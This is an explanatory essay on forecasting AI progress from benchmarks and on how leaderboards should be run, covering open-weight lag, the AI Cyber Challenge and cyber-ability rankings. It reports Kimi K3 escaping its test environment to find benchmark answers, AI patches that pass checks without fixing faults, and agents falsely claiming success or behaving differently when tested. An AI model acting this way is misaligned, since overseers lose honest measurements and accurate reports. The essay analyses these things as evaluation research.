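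$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \delta)}}$$

A computer then finds the values that best fit all the results. CAISI scales the abilities so that a 200-point increase triples the odds of success, which makes its points nearly the same size as Elo points. This method removes the ceiling only while some tasks remain too hard for the best models, so testers have to keep adding such tasks. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, argues that each benchmark suits the models of a particular era and that no single set of benchmarks suits all models.

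### Extrapolating the Netflix Prize

By October 2007, one year into the contest, the best team had improved on Netflix's own system by 8.43%, against a target of 10%. Suppose a forecaster had only that figure and Simon Funk's 6.31% from April, about halfway through the contest's first year. This is a rough exercise, because Funk may not have been leading in April. Three simple curves, each fitted to both numbers or to the later one alone, give very different forecasts.

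| Assumption | Forecast for October 2008 | Forecast date for 10% |
|---|---|---|
| The same gain every year | 16.9% | December 2007 |
| The same gain each time the contest's age doubles | 10.6% | June 2008 |
| Each half-year's gain is 34% of the one before | 9.4% | Never |
| *What happened* | *9.44%* | *June 2009* |

The straight-line forecast of Netflix Prize scores was far off. The most pessimistic curve was almost exactly right for a year, but it levels off at 9.5%, below the 10% improvement needed to win, so it wrongly implied that nobody would win the million dollars. The leading teams got past that level partly by merging, and a curve fitted to separate teams' scores couldn't show what they would achieve together. A forecaster might still have guessed that mergers would matter, because the first big ones came just before the 2007 deadline.

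### Chess and Go

Chess has one of the longest records of AI performance. *Historic trends in chess AI*, by the research group AI Impacts, tracks the best rating on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018. It measures a jump by how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. It found no jump of ten years or more, and the most notable, in 2008, equaled four years. A new version of Rybka took the lead that year, but the association also moved some programs to a faster computer, and the average program on the list gained about 120 points.

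Even when progress follows a smooth curve, forecasters can misjudge its pace. At Grace's long-run rate of about 50 points a year, a forecaster in 2016 would have expected a gain of about 250 points over the next five years. The Stockfish team measured a gain of at least 400 points, although its tests differed from Grace's.

Grace estimated that Go programs had gained about one handicap stone a year. A handicap stone is a free move for the weaker player at the start of the game. In spring 2014, Rémi Coulom's Crazy Stone beat a top professional with a handicap of four stones, so at that rate programs would play top professionals evenly in about 2018. Coulom guessed that a machine would need perhaps ten years to win without a handicap, but said he didn't like to make predictions.

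DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016. Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time* reports that many people had expected to wait at least another decade. The simple trend was about two years too late and Coulom about eight, so in this case a forecaster would have done better to extend the trend than to ask the leading expert.

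The trend was much worse at predicting how strong the new program would be. AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other leading Go programs, which corresponds to a lead of nearly 1,100 Elo points. Because AlphaGo lost only one game, this estimate is imprecise, and the true lead could have been anywhere from about 800 to 1,700 points. Even a lead of 800 points is far more than a normal year's progress.

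### The 2012 ImageNet result

In the annual ImageNet contest, programs had to label photographs. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* gives 28.2% as the best error rate in the first contest, in 2010. The best entry in 2011 got 25.8% wrong. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, got 16.4% wrong.

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* shows that the size of AlexNet's break from the earlier trend depends on the unit used to measure it.

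| Unit | Change, 2010–11 | Change, 2011–12 | Size of the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | −2.4 points | −9.4 points | 3 years |
| Logarithm of the error rate (base 2) | −0.13 | −0.65 | 4 years |
| 1 ÷ error rate | +0.33 | +2.22 | 6 years |

In the first row, the error fell almost four times as much in 2012 as in the year before, so AlexNet was about three years ahead of the earlier trend. In the other two units, each percentage point counts for more as the error gets smaller. AI Impacts considers these units more plausible, because cutting the error from 50% to 49% should be easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. But all three figures are based on a trend of only two contests, so nobody can say confidently how unusual the jump was.

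### Who made the breaks, and who could have seen them coming

AlexNet's developers came from neural network research, and most of the people they beat had built their careers on other methods of computer vision. They trained the network without an enormous budget, in about a week, on two graphics cards sold for video games. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* notes that few machine-learning researchers used such chips before 2012. So the outsiders had more computing power mainly because they had learned to use hardware that anyone could buy. They also needed a large set of labelled photographs, which ImageNet provided. Fei-Fei Li, who led the work on ImageNet, recalls in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* that before ImageNet "people did not believe in data".

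DeepMind, the Google company that built AlphaGo, was a richer outsider to the Go contests. It had 20 people on the project, according to Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master*, but some of them were contest regulars. Aja Huang had written Erica, which won the Go tournament at the 2010 Computer Olympiad, and David Silver had worked on the methods behind MoGo. AlphaGo combined the tree search that Go programmers had developed in their tournaments with large neural networks, which came from outside computer Go. Stockfish's jump in 2020 also came from a borrowed technique, an evaluation method from shogi.

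The warnings came from outside the record curves. In 2011 a Swiss group won a contest in recognising traffic signs with neural networks that it had trained on graphics cards. In December 2014, about a year before AlphaGo's results came out, Huang, Silver and two colleagues described a neural network that beat GNU Go, an older free program, in 97% of games without looking ahead. A forecaster who followed neighbouring fields could have given a higher probability to a break in the trend, but probably couldn't have predicted its date. The right warnings are also easy to pick out afterwards, and nobody seems to have counted how many methods looked just as promising and came to nothing.

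### Can one project pull away?

DeepMind's lead in Go raised an older question about whether a single AI project could leave all the others behind. The economist Robin Hanson and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued about this on a blog in 2008. Both expected machine intelligence to transform the economy. Hanson expected many systems to improve together, while Yudkowsky thought one AI could improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world within weeks or even hours, a process they called "FOOM".

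Much of the disagreement was about copying. In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, Yudkowsky pointed out that AI programs of the time had so little in common that nobody could buy a database of what one program had learned and plug it into another. He argued that an AI would find it much easier to change its own code than to sell the change to a rival with a different design, so its improvements would mostly stay with it and compound. He added that widespread sharing between AIs wouldn't help people much, because human brains can't install the upgrades.

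Hanson answered in *Shared AI Wins* that almost every technology begins with a confusing variety of designs and then settles on a standard. After that, competitors make small changes to the standard design and can use each other's work. "Loners who start all over from scratch rarely beat established groups", he wrote. He also expected leaks and shared sources to limit how far any developer got ahead.

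*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the predictions in the debate, judges each one by which man's view would have left a reader less surprised. It favours Hanson on copying, because most AI developers now use the transformer, an improvement to it helps with speech and images as well as text, and people routinely adapt one trained network to a new task. It also favours him on the importance of computing power. It favours Yudkowsky on Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts that Hanson considered promising. These verdicts seem right, but they concern side questions. The review couldn't score the main question, which was what happens when an AI can do most of the work of improving itself.

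Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argued that Go supported his side of the debate. AlphaGo Zero had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge, had a simpler design than its predecessor and was stronger after three days of playing itself. Its progress was even faster than he expected, and he admitted that he would have "lost money betting against" its speed. Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more good general tool for narrow tasks, and that a system as broad as the economy would still need a great many parts.

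Yudkowsky also wrote that if nobody else could build an AlphaGo Zero, the reason must be Google's special chips, DeepMind's expertise or both. But others could build one. Seven months after DeepMind published the method, Facebook released an open program that beat top Korean professionals, and the volunteers behind Leela Zero were building another. DeepMind had been far ahead for about two years by the time it published. The case supports Yudkowsky's view that one laboratory can get far ahead, and Hanson's view that the lead disappears quickly once the method is public.

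### The copying delay

A simple model makes the disagreement more precise. Suppose the leader's ability L grows by g points a month, and rivals copy each improvement d months after the leader makes it. The rivals are then always where the leader was d months ago, and the gap is

$$L(t) - L(t-d) = g\,d$$

If the leader gains 10 points a month, the gap is 20 points when rivals need 2 months to copy and 120 points when secrecy stretches the delay to 12 months. Openness could also slow the leader, since people may work less hard when rivals can take the results. But even if the leader gained only 8 points a month, a 2-month delay would leave a gap of only 16 points.

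Hanson in effect expected d, the rivals' lag in months, to stay small. Yudkowsky expected d to grow because rivals couldn't use the leader's improvements, and g, the leader's rate of improvement, to grow because the AI would be improving itself. If g rises tenfold, the gap in ability also rises tenfold even if rivals stay four months behind, so a steady lag doesn't guarantee a steady balance of power.

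When ability grows exponentially, a follower with a fixed delay trails the leader by a constant ratio rather than a constant difference. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on the time a person would need. For the best closed models, whose weights are private, this length doubles every 5.5 months. Open-weight models trail them by about 4.4 months, so at any given time the closed models can handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long.

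Mozilla also gives a shorter doubling time for open models, 3.9 months. In the copying model, followers can improve faster than the leader while the delay is shrinking, but they can't pass the leader by copying. It would therefore be a poor forecast to assume that both rates will continue, with open models catching up in about 11 months and then pulling ahead.

### How far open-weight models trail

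The most recent of many estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones is *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day when a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337 points, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points.

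Epoch AI makes similar comparisons on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and its *Open-weight models* lists others for particular skills. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated how long open-weight models take to match the frontier at cyberattacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

| Estimate | Date | What it measures | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
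| Epoch AI | October 2025 | ECI | 3 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | ECI | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyberattack skills | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6–7 months |
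| Raschka | December 2026 | Progress Index | 3 months |

Some of the spread comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own figures put its V4 Pro model about two months behind, but CAISI, which included tests that aren't public, put it about eight months behind. The model came within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on three mathematics tests, but both scored at least 96%, too close to the ceiling to show a gap. On a private programming test, it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%. CAISI belongs to the US government and was judging a Chinese model, but it says it chose its tests before seeing the results. *How far behind are open models?* also found a longer delay on private tests. Across 17 benchmarks, the delay was 8–10 months on private ones and 4–6 months on public ones.

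The estimated delay also depends on how months are counted. According to Epoch AI, the four-month delay corresponded to 8 ECI points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, but those two models came out eight and a half months apart. This may be partly because closed models improve in jumps. GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 that November. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, scored 151.6 the following April. If no other closed model passed that level first, Kimi was five months behind Gemini. If closed models had instead improved steadily between those two releases, they would have passed 151.6 in late September, nearly seven months before Kimi. CAISI fits smooth trend lines, which may be one reason its estimate is longer.

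The delay also changes from day to day. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and it fell another 29 days behind over the next 29 days because no better open-weight model appeared. A single release can also change the delay a lot. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts the widest gap, nearly ten months, at DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. By Raschka's count, DeepSeek-R1 was only 130 days behind a month later.

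A delay of three to eight months therefore seems a fair estimate, with longer delays more likely on new or private tests. So far, this fits Hanson's view better than Yudkowsky's. But all these estimates start from the day a closed model became public. If a laboratory uses a model privately for three months before releasing it, and others match it four months after release, the real delay is seven months. Raschka makes the same point.

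### Where the comparison with AI laboratories fails

Almost anyone can enter a chess league, but very few companies can pay to train a leading AI model. Catching up, however, costs far less than leading. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about 86 times as much training compute as Kimi K2.5, which came out six and a half months later and scored slightly higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Grok figure is speculative, but the gap is too large to be only an error. The lower cost keeps followers close, but it doesn't show that any of them could take the lead. A newcomer working at home could climb to fourth place in the Netflix Prize, but a similar rise is unlikely among developers of the largest models.

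The leading laboratories also publish scores but keep their code secret, so contests with open code may be a poor guide. The Netflix Prize is a better one, because its entrants mostly saw each other's scores and read a few papers. Its two best teams still finished in a tie. The top laboratories are close as well. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic were two ECI points apart in September 2026. However, Netflix made its yearly winners publish their methods, and no such rule applies to AI laboratories, so d could grow if they publish less.

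AI models do far more than play one game, and this is the hardest objection to answer when using contest records to forecast AI. An index of many benchmarks partly deals with this, and it should be easier to extrapolate than a single contest because jumps in one skill average out. But that averaging can also hide the jump that matters most. AISI reported that in April 2026 GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen since it began testing in 2023. On the ECI, a general index, GPT-5.5 scored only 2 points above GPT-5.4, which had come out seven weeks earlier. AISI also warns that its measured delay doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match those jumps. It treats the delay as time for defenders to prepare, but GPT-5.5's ECI score would have given defenders who watched only that index little reason to hurry.

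### Using an index to forecast

The ECI is a good starting point for learning to read a leaderboard as evidence about the future, because it has no fixed ceiling and covers many tasks. Someone using it should first check that all the scores come from the same version of the scale. Raschka chose the Progress Index because Artificial Analysis changes the tests in its better-known Intelligence Index between versions.

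It also helps to test the method on past results before trusting it. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the index rose from 150.0 to 158.2, or about 1 point a month. Extending that line gives about 163 for mid-September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 166, so after five months the forecast was already about three months behind. From April to September, the pace was about 1.6 points a month. A straight line from 166 gives 178 for September 2027 at the slower pace and 186 at the faster one. A forecast should span at least that range, which means a gain of between one and a half and two and a half times the gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

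Small differences in rank deserve little weight. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 a range of 155.4 to 165.8, much wider than the two-point gap between the leaders in September. Most models have similarly lopsided ranges, so part of the uncertainty, though not necessarily all of it, probably affects the whole scale and would cancel out when comparing models.

Forecasters should use the score closest to their question. In September, GPT-6 Astra led the overall index and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 in software engineering. A forecast of when AI will take over programming work should therefore use the software score, while one about cyberattacks should use the cyber index, where the delay for open-weight models is six to seven months instead of four. Private tests, where they exist, are usually the better guide.

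A forecast should also allow for a sudden jump. The jump in ImageNet equalled three to six years of ordinary progress, and the one in chess equalled four. The index won't show where the next jump will come from, so it helps to check whether anyone has tried methods that have just started to work in a neighbouring field.

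## Rules for open leaderboards

Forecasters use leaderboards to measure progress, but developers also work to climb them, so whoever chooses how entries are scored influences what people build. Entrants in a contest that rewards breaking into computer systems will get better at it, but some of them would work on repairs if the contest rewarded those instead.

### The organiser's choices

The rules for ranking AI systems can vary widely. From 2023 to 2025, DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge for systems that find and fix software flaws. In Game Arena, which Google and its subsidiary Kaggle launched in August 2025, AI models play each other at games such as chess. Arena ranks chatbots mainly by visitors' votes.

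| Choice | AI Cyber Challenge | Game Arena | Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| What earns points? | Finding, fixing and explaining flaws | Winning games | Winning votes |
| Who may enter? | Teams that qualify | Models that the operators add | Models from any developer, within limits |
| How often? | One scored run, after three unscored ones | Over 100 games against each rival | Several variants before release |
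| Must entrants release code? | Yes, to accept prize money | No | No |
| Are the tests hidden? | Yes, until the run | No, but each game is different | Visitors keep writing new ones |
| Who can check the result? | Organisers, and later researchers | Anyone can read the test programs | Mainly Arena |

An organiser can impose only rules that entrants will tolerate. DARPA offered about $30 million in prizes and required anyone who accepted prize money to publish their software as open source, according to *What's in the SOSS?*, a podcast from the Open Source Security Foundation. Arena couldn't easily copy this rule, because the leading AI companies would probably leave the ranking rather than publish their models, and few people would consult a ranking without them.

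Hidden tests are harder to train on but harder for outsiders to check. An organiser can get most of the benefits of both hidden and public tests by showing the tests and the logs to an independent auditor, then publishing them once the test is retired. The logs matter because they can show how a model got its score. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 escaped from its test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

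### Operators with a stake in the result

Arena began in 2023 as a university research project and now sells services to companies that it ranks. In September 2025 it introduced AI Evaluations, which gives AI laboratories and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform. By June 2026 its revenue was running at $100 million a year, according to Constantin (2026) in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. Arena's chief executive acknowledged that customers pay for what they use, so an unhappy laboratory could buy less.

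Arena's investors create a second conflict of interest. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led Arena's October funding round, which valued the company at $3.1 billion. Lightspeed has also invested in Anthropic, and Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI. Because the two firms backed rival AI companies, the danger of favouritism towards any one company may be limited.

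In its funding announcement, quoted by IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), Arena argued that the world needs a neutral third party to test AI in real use. But Arena ranks its paying customers' models, a conflict of interest similar to that of credit-rating agencies, which take money from the companies whose debt they rate. Nobody seems to have shown that Arena raises its customers' scores, and using votes from strangers leaves it less discretion than a panel of judges would have. It still decides which votes to discard, which models to test most and which skills get their own ranking. Arena could ease the worry by publishing enough of its votes for others to recalculate the scores, or by having an outside auditor do so.

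Google has a more direct conflict of interest in Game Arena because it runs the contest and enters its own models. Its main safeguard, described in Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, is that anyone can read the game environments and the "harnesses", the programs that connect each model to a game and enforce the rules. A rival could check, for example, whether a harness describes the chessboard in a format that favors Gemini.

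The final ranking comes from more than a hundred games between every pair of models. If no games are drawn, 100 games between two equal models give a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points, or 70 Elo points. With eight models, each plays about 700 games, and the margin on its overall score falls to about 4 percentage points. This is much more reliable than Game Arena's opening knockout exhibition, which OpenAI's o3 won. The Decoder's *Eight frontier AI models battle in chess for Game Arena's first tournament* lists Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and models from OpenAI, xAI and Moonshot among the entrants.

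Even when the test programs are open, someone still has to decide which games should count. Google's researchers have used games to develop AI for more than a decade, and the company could favour itself without changing any scores by adding games its models play well. Having an outside committee choose the games would remove much of the suspicion of bias.

### What the law covers

The European Union's AI Act has some of the most explicit legal provisions on benchmarks. It requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, and it requires makers of high-risk systems to state the systems' accuracy in the instructions for use. The Commission can also consider benchmark results when deciding whether a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of harm on a large scale. Developers of models that pose this risk must evaluate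 them with standardised methods and try to make them misbehave.

American rules leave more to the developer. In its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, the National Institute of Standards and Technology recommends that organisations document their test sets and metrics. A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks but doesn't prescribe a benchmark. The institute's AI centre, CAISI, publishes comparisons of models, but these don't set rules for anyone else's tests.

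China has gone further towards a legal pass mark. Under a 2024 technical standard, providers of generative AI services must assemble at least 2,000 test questions, and a model must refuse at least 95% of the sampled questions that it ought to refuse. Providers can write the questions and run the assessment themselves, so a high score may partly reflect an easy test. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have published a voluntary specification for measuring how well a program sorts things into categories.

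These provisions are voluntary or apply to companies that make or offer AI systems, so none seems to regulate public leaderboards as such. Operators must still obey ordinary laws, such as those on false advertising and those on personal data, which helped to end the second Netflix contest. But no law described here requires an operator to disclose how many variants a company tested, or to keep its sales staff away from its scores. A government could influence these practices without new legislation by considering a benchmark result in its own purchasing only if the operator had disclosed them.

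### Rewarding repairs: the AI Cyber Challenge

Some people propose using contests to make AI safer, by scoring qualities such as robustness and honesty or by rewarding defensive work. The AI Cyber Challenge is a large test of rewarding defensive work. Forty-two teams entered the semifinal in 2024, and seven reached the final in August 2025. Each finalist received $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. Its system then had to search real open-source programs for flaws for about 143 hours without human help. The organisers had planted most of the flaws so that a language model couldn't recall the answers from its training data.

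In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) describe scoring that favoured useful work. Teams earned up to 2 points for an input that proved a flaw existed, up to 6 for a patch that fixed it, and up to 1 for correctly judging whether a security alert was genuine. They could gain up to 7 more by linking the proof, patch and alert for the same flaw, or lose up to 7 by linking them wrongly. A system that only found ways to attack could therefore earn no more than 2 of the 16 points available for such a flaw. Points also shrank by up to half as time passed.

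Wrong submissions reduced a team's score for each program. Zhang and colleagues give examples that fit a simple formula, where r is the share of submissions that were accurate:

$$\text{reduction} = (1-r)^4$$

The organisers wanted the penalty to discourage spam without making teams afraid to experiment. A team that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing, and one that was right half the time lost only 6%. At 40% accuracy the loss was 13%, and by the same formula a team at 20% would lose 41%. The penalty still decided second place, because Theori had more points than Trail of Bits before penalties but lost 16.3 of them and finished 8.7 points behind. The difference was worth $1.5 million in prize money.

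DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that in the final the teams together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), at an average cost of about $152 per task. In the semifinal they had found 37% and patched 25%. These figures don't measure how much the contest improved the systems, because the tasks and budgets changed between the rounds and commercial language models also improved during the year.

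Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, nearly 80% more than the runner-up. It gained most of its lead late in the run, after its closest rivals' systems had stopped working. Zhang and colleagues later tried two ordinary methods on the same 63 flaws. Fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until it breaks, found 34 of them. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, when given an input that triggered each flaw, correctly patched 33. The researchers conclude that a system that reliably applied such basic methods would have finished in the top three.

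The scoreboard therefore measured reliability at least as much as new ideas. Rewarding reliability is reasonable for a tool that has to run unattended, but it makes the ranking a poor guide to which research was best. Zhang and colleagues include members of Team Atlanta and of Kudu Dynamics, a company that helped organise the contest, so they write as insiders, though fairly critical ones.

### What became of the systems

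Four of the seven finalists published their systems on the day of the results, and the other three did so later. Publishing the code didn't make the systems easy to use, because many depended on the computing setup that DARPA had provided for the contest (Diecks, 2026, *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*). Team Atlanta's university laboratory built a free framework, OSS-CRS, that lets people run different systems on their own machines and combine their results. The Open Source Security Foundation adopted it in April 2026. DARPA and its partner agency had also set aside $1.4 million for teams that applied their technology to important software.

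Woeste, in *Hack to the Future*, gives figures for three teams' later work.

| Team | Flaws found after the contest | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FuzzingBrain | 62 in 26 projects | 43 confirmed, 36 fixed |
| Team Atlanta | 25 in 16 projects | 9 fixed, 8 more confirmed |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 12 related to the Linux kernel, 10 elsewhere | Not given |

This is a good return for software that anyone can now use, but the teams that built the systems made all of these discoveries. The figures don't show how much outsiders have gained from the released code.

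During the final, the systems had also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 at the time, Zhang and colleagues counted 25, and Woeste reports 27 that a testing company later reproduced. Some weren't security problems by the projects' own standards. The maintainers of Apache POI, for example, warn users to expect any kind of error message when the program reads a document, so an input that only triggered an error message didn't count. An automated contest can easily give points for findings that a maintainer would consider a waste of time.

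### Can entrants game a safety score?

Repairs are hard to score because a patch can stop a crash without fixing the fault. Zhang and colleagues had two people review each patch that passed the automatic checks. The reviewers rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 patches and 26 of the 57 from an agent designed for security work. Some patches for endless loops just limited the number of repetitions. Another patch prevented a crash by removing an instruction that released memory, so the program would have slowly used more and more of it. Diecks similarly reports that, in a review of 630 AI-written patches, 20–40% were wrong despite passing every automatic test.

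None of this required any intention to cheat, but if developers train systems to maximise such a score, they will reward patches like these along with the good ones. As a partial remedy, the contest's organisers tested each patch in the final against every team's proofs for that flaw, so a fix that blocked only one route to it would often fail. This method doesn't catch a patch that breaks some other part of the program.

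In October 2026, Arena began ranking models on alignment, or how well their behaviour matches what people want. IT之家 reports that the ranking penalises models for doing things the user didn't ask for, attributing statements to the wrong source, and falsely claiming to have finished a task. In the preliminary results, several OpenAI models were near the top and Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth.

Suppose one agent completes 60 out of 100 tasks and falsely claims to have completed 10 of the others. A second agent completes 30 and correctly reports that it failed the other 70. If the operator ranks agents only by how few false claims they make, the second agent wins even though it completed half as many tasks. A developer could then raise a model's rank by making it more cautious.

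A better score would ask the agent for the probability p that it has succeeded, and charge a penalty of (1 − p)² if it has and p² if it hasn't. If the true chance of success is q, the expected penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The first term on the right is zero only when p equals q, so the agent does best by reporting its true chance of success. If that chance is 70%, the average penalty is 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for claiming certainty. But an agent that deliberately fails every task and reports 0% receives no penalty. The operator would still have to count completed tasks separately and verify them in a way the agent couldn't fool.

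Arena also warned in its announcement that a fixed benchmark stops working once a model recognises that it is being tested. This is a bigger problem for honesty than for chess, because an engine that plays well only during tests has still proved its ability, but a model's honesty when it knows it is being tested shows very little about how it will treat users. Safety contests therefore need tests that look like ordinary use, so Arena's real conversations are useful despite the company's conflicts of interest.

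### Ranking models by their ability to attack

Governments already test how well AI models can attack computer systems and publish some of the results. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest cyber range (a simulated network that models can attack without harming anyone) that Britain's AI Security Institute had built. Such a result gives defenders a warning they wouldn't get from a general index.

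Comparisons help people decide what to pay attention to. CAISI gave Kimi K3 a score of 32% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards a working attack. The previous leader among open-weight models, GLM-5.2, scored 24%, according to TechInformed. But K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing in 41 tasks involving the part of Chrome that runs web programs, while the strongest models in the comparison did so in 20 on average. Someone who knew only that K3 was close to the leaders on general benchmarks would have overestimated this danger. The agencies also found that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, which matters to anyone deciding whether to offer it to the public.

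Public rankings can also make the danger worse. First place is good publicity, so a company may train a model to win it. This is especially easy when a benchmark automatically checks whether an attack worked, because a developer can use the same check to reward the model during training. If entrants publish their methods, others can copy them, as they did in the MATLAB contests. Criminals can also use a ranking of open-weight models to choose which one to download.

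An organiser could keep some of the benefits without naming a winner by publishing broad levels, such as "can attack a small, poorly defended network", and withholding the tasks and successful attacks. Defenders would still get a warning when a model reached a new level, but a company would gain no publicity from a small improvement within a level. However, outsiders would have less evidence to check the organiser's judgement.

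### A lower score by choice: Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot deliberately gave up part of a high hacking score by removing material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the model's weights in November 2026. Constantin reports the results of Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the material | 90.5% |
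| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But it undid only a sixth of the improvement over K3, or about a quarter when measured in log odds of success, which account for the ceiling at 100%. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) notes that the new model had received much more training by trial and error across hundreds of kinds of task. Most of its hacking ability probably came with its general programming skill, which Moonshot did not want to remove.

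The model's other abilities seem to have suffered little. Moonshot reported 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just below Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and well above GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. A coding score for the version trained on the hacking material would make the loss easier to judge. It is also unclear how long the reduction will last, since anyone with the weights can train the model further on whatever they like.

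On a public ranking of hacking skill, Moonshot would have dropped from first place to second among these models for acting responsibly. Under a system of broad levels, both versions might have received the same grade, so Moonshot would have been neither penalised nor rewarded for its restraint. An organiser that wants to encourage such decisions could publish how much of a model's dangerous ability its developer removed and how much useful ability was left. However, a company could exaggerate the reduction by first training an unusually dangerous version.

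### Full openness or restricted access

Defenders of openness argue that secrecy mostly hurts the people who need protection. Many important open-source programs depend on a few maintainers with little money, who are unlikely to be among the first to get access to a restricted system. The AI Cyber Challenge gave everyone tools that can find and repair software flaws, and its teams went on to find dozens more. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could learn from the same systems, but think the benefit to defenders is greater. Determined attackers can also build their own tools or steal them. Openness also lets independent researchers check a company's claims. Outsiders couldn't examine the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro until Moonshot released them, and they still can't examine those of the leading closed models. If only a few companies and governments can study dangerous abilities,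 everyone else has to trust their account of the risks.

Supporters of restricted access reply that attackers gain more from open access than defenders do. An attacker needs only one unfixed flaw, while a maintainer has to check each report, write a patch and persuade users to install it. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards. Restrictions may also slow the spread of dangerous skills between companies. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 was weak at hacking because Moonshot had trained it on answers from Anthropic's Claude, which blocks advanced hacking requests. If so, the block kept hacking skills from spreading along with Claude's other skills. This is only a hypothesis, and Moonshot's next model was far better at hacking, but even a few months' delay gives defenders time to repair their systems. Under restricted access,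 they could use the strongest tools during that time, while most attackers could not.

Much of this disagreement is about how quickly flaws can be fixed. By the time of Woeste's count, maintainers had confirmed 43 of the flaws FuzzingBrain found and fixed 36. If every fixed flaw was among the confirmed ones, seven real flaws remained unfixed, and someone else with a similar tool might find them. Without the tool, though, many of the other 36 might still be unfixed too. Openness looks better than restriction where maintainers can fix flaws quickly, but not where repairs take years, as they may in hospital equipment or power stations.

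An organiser can set different release rules for different contest outputs. It can publish the scoring rules and repair tools immediately, but hold back working attacks until maintainers have had time to respond. When it isn't sure whether something is safe to release, there is a good argument for waiting, because it can't take back what it has published.
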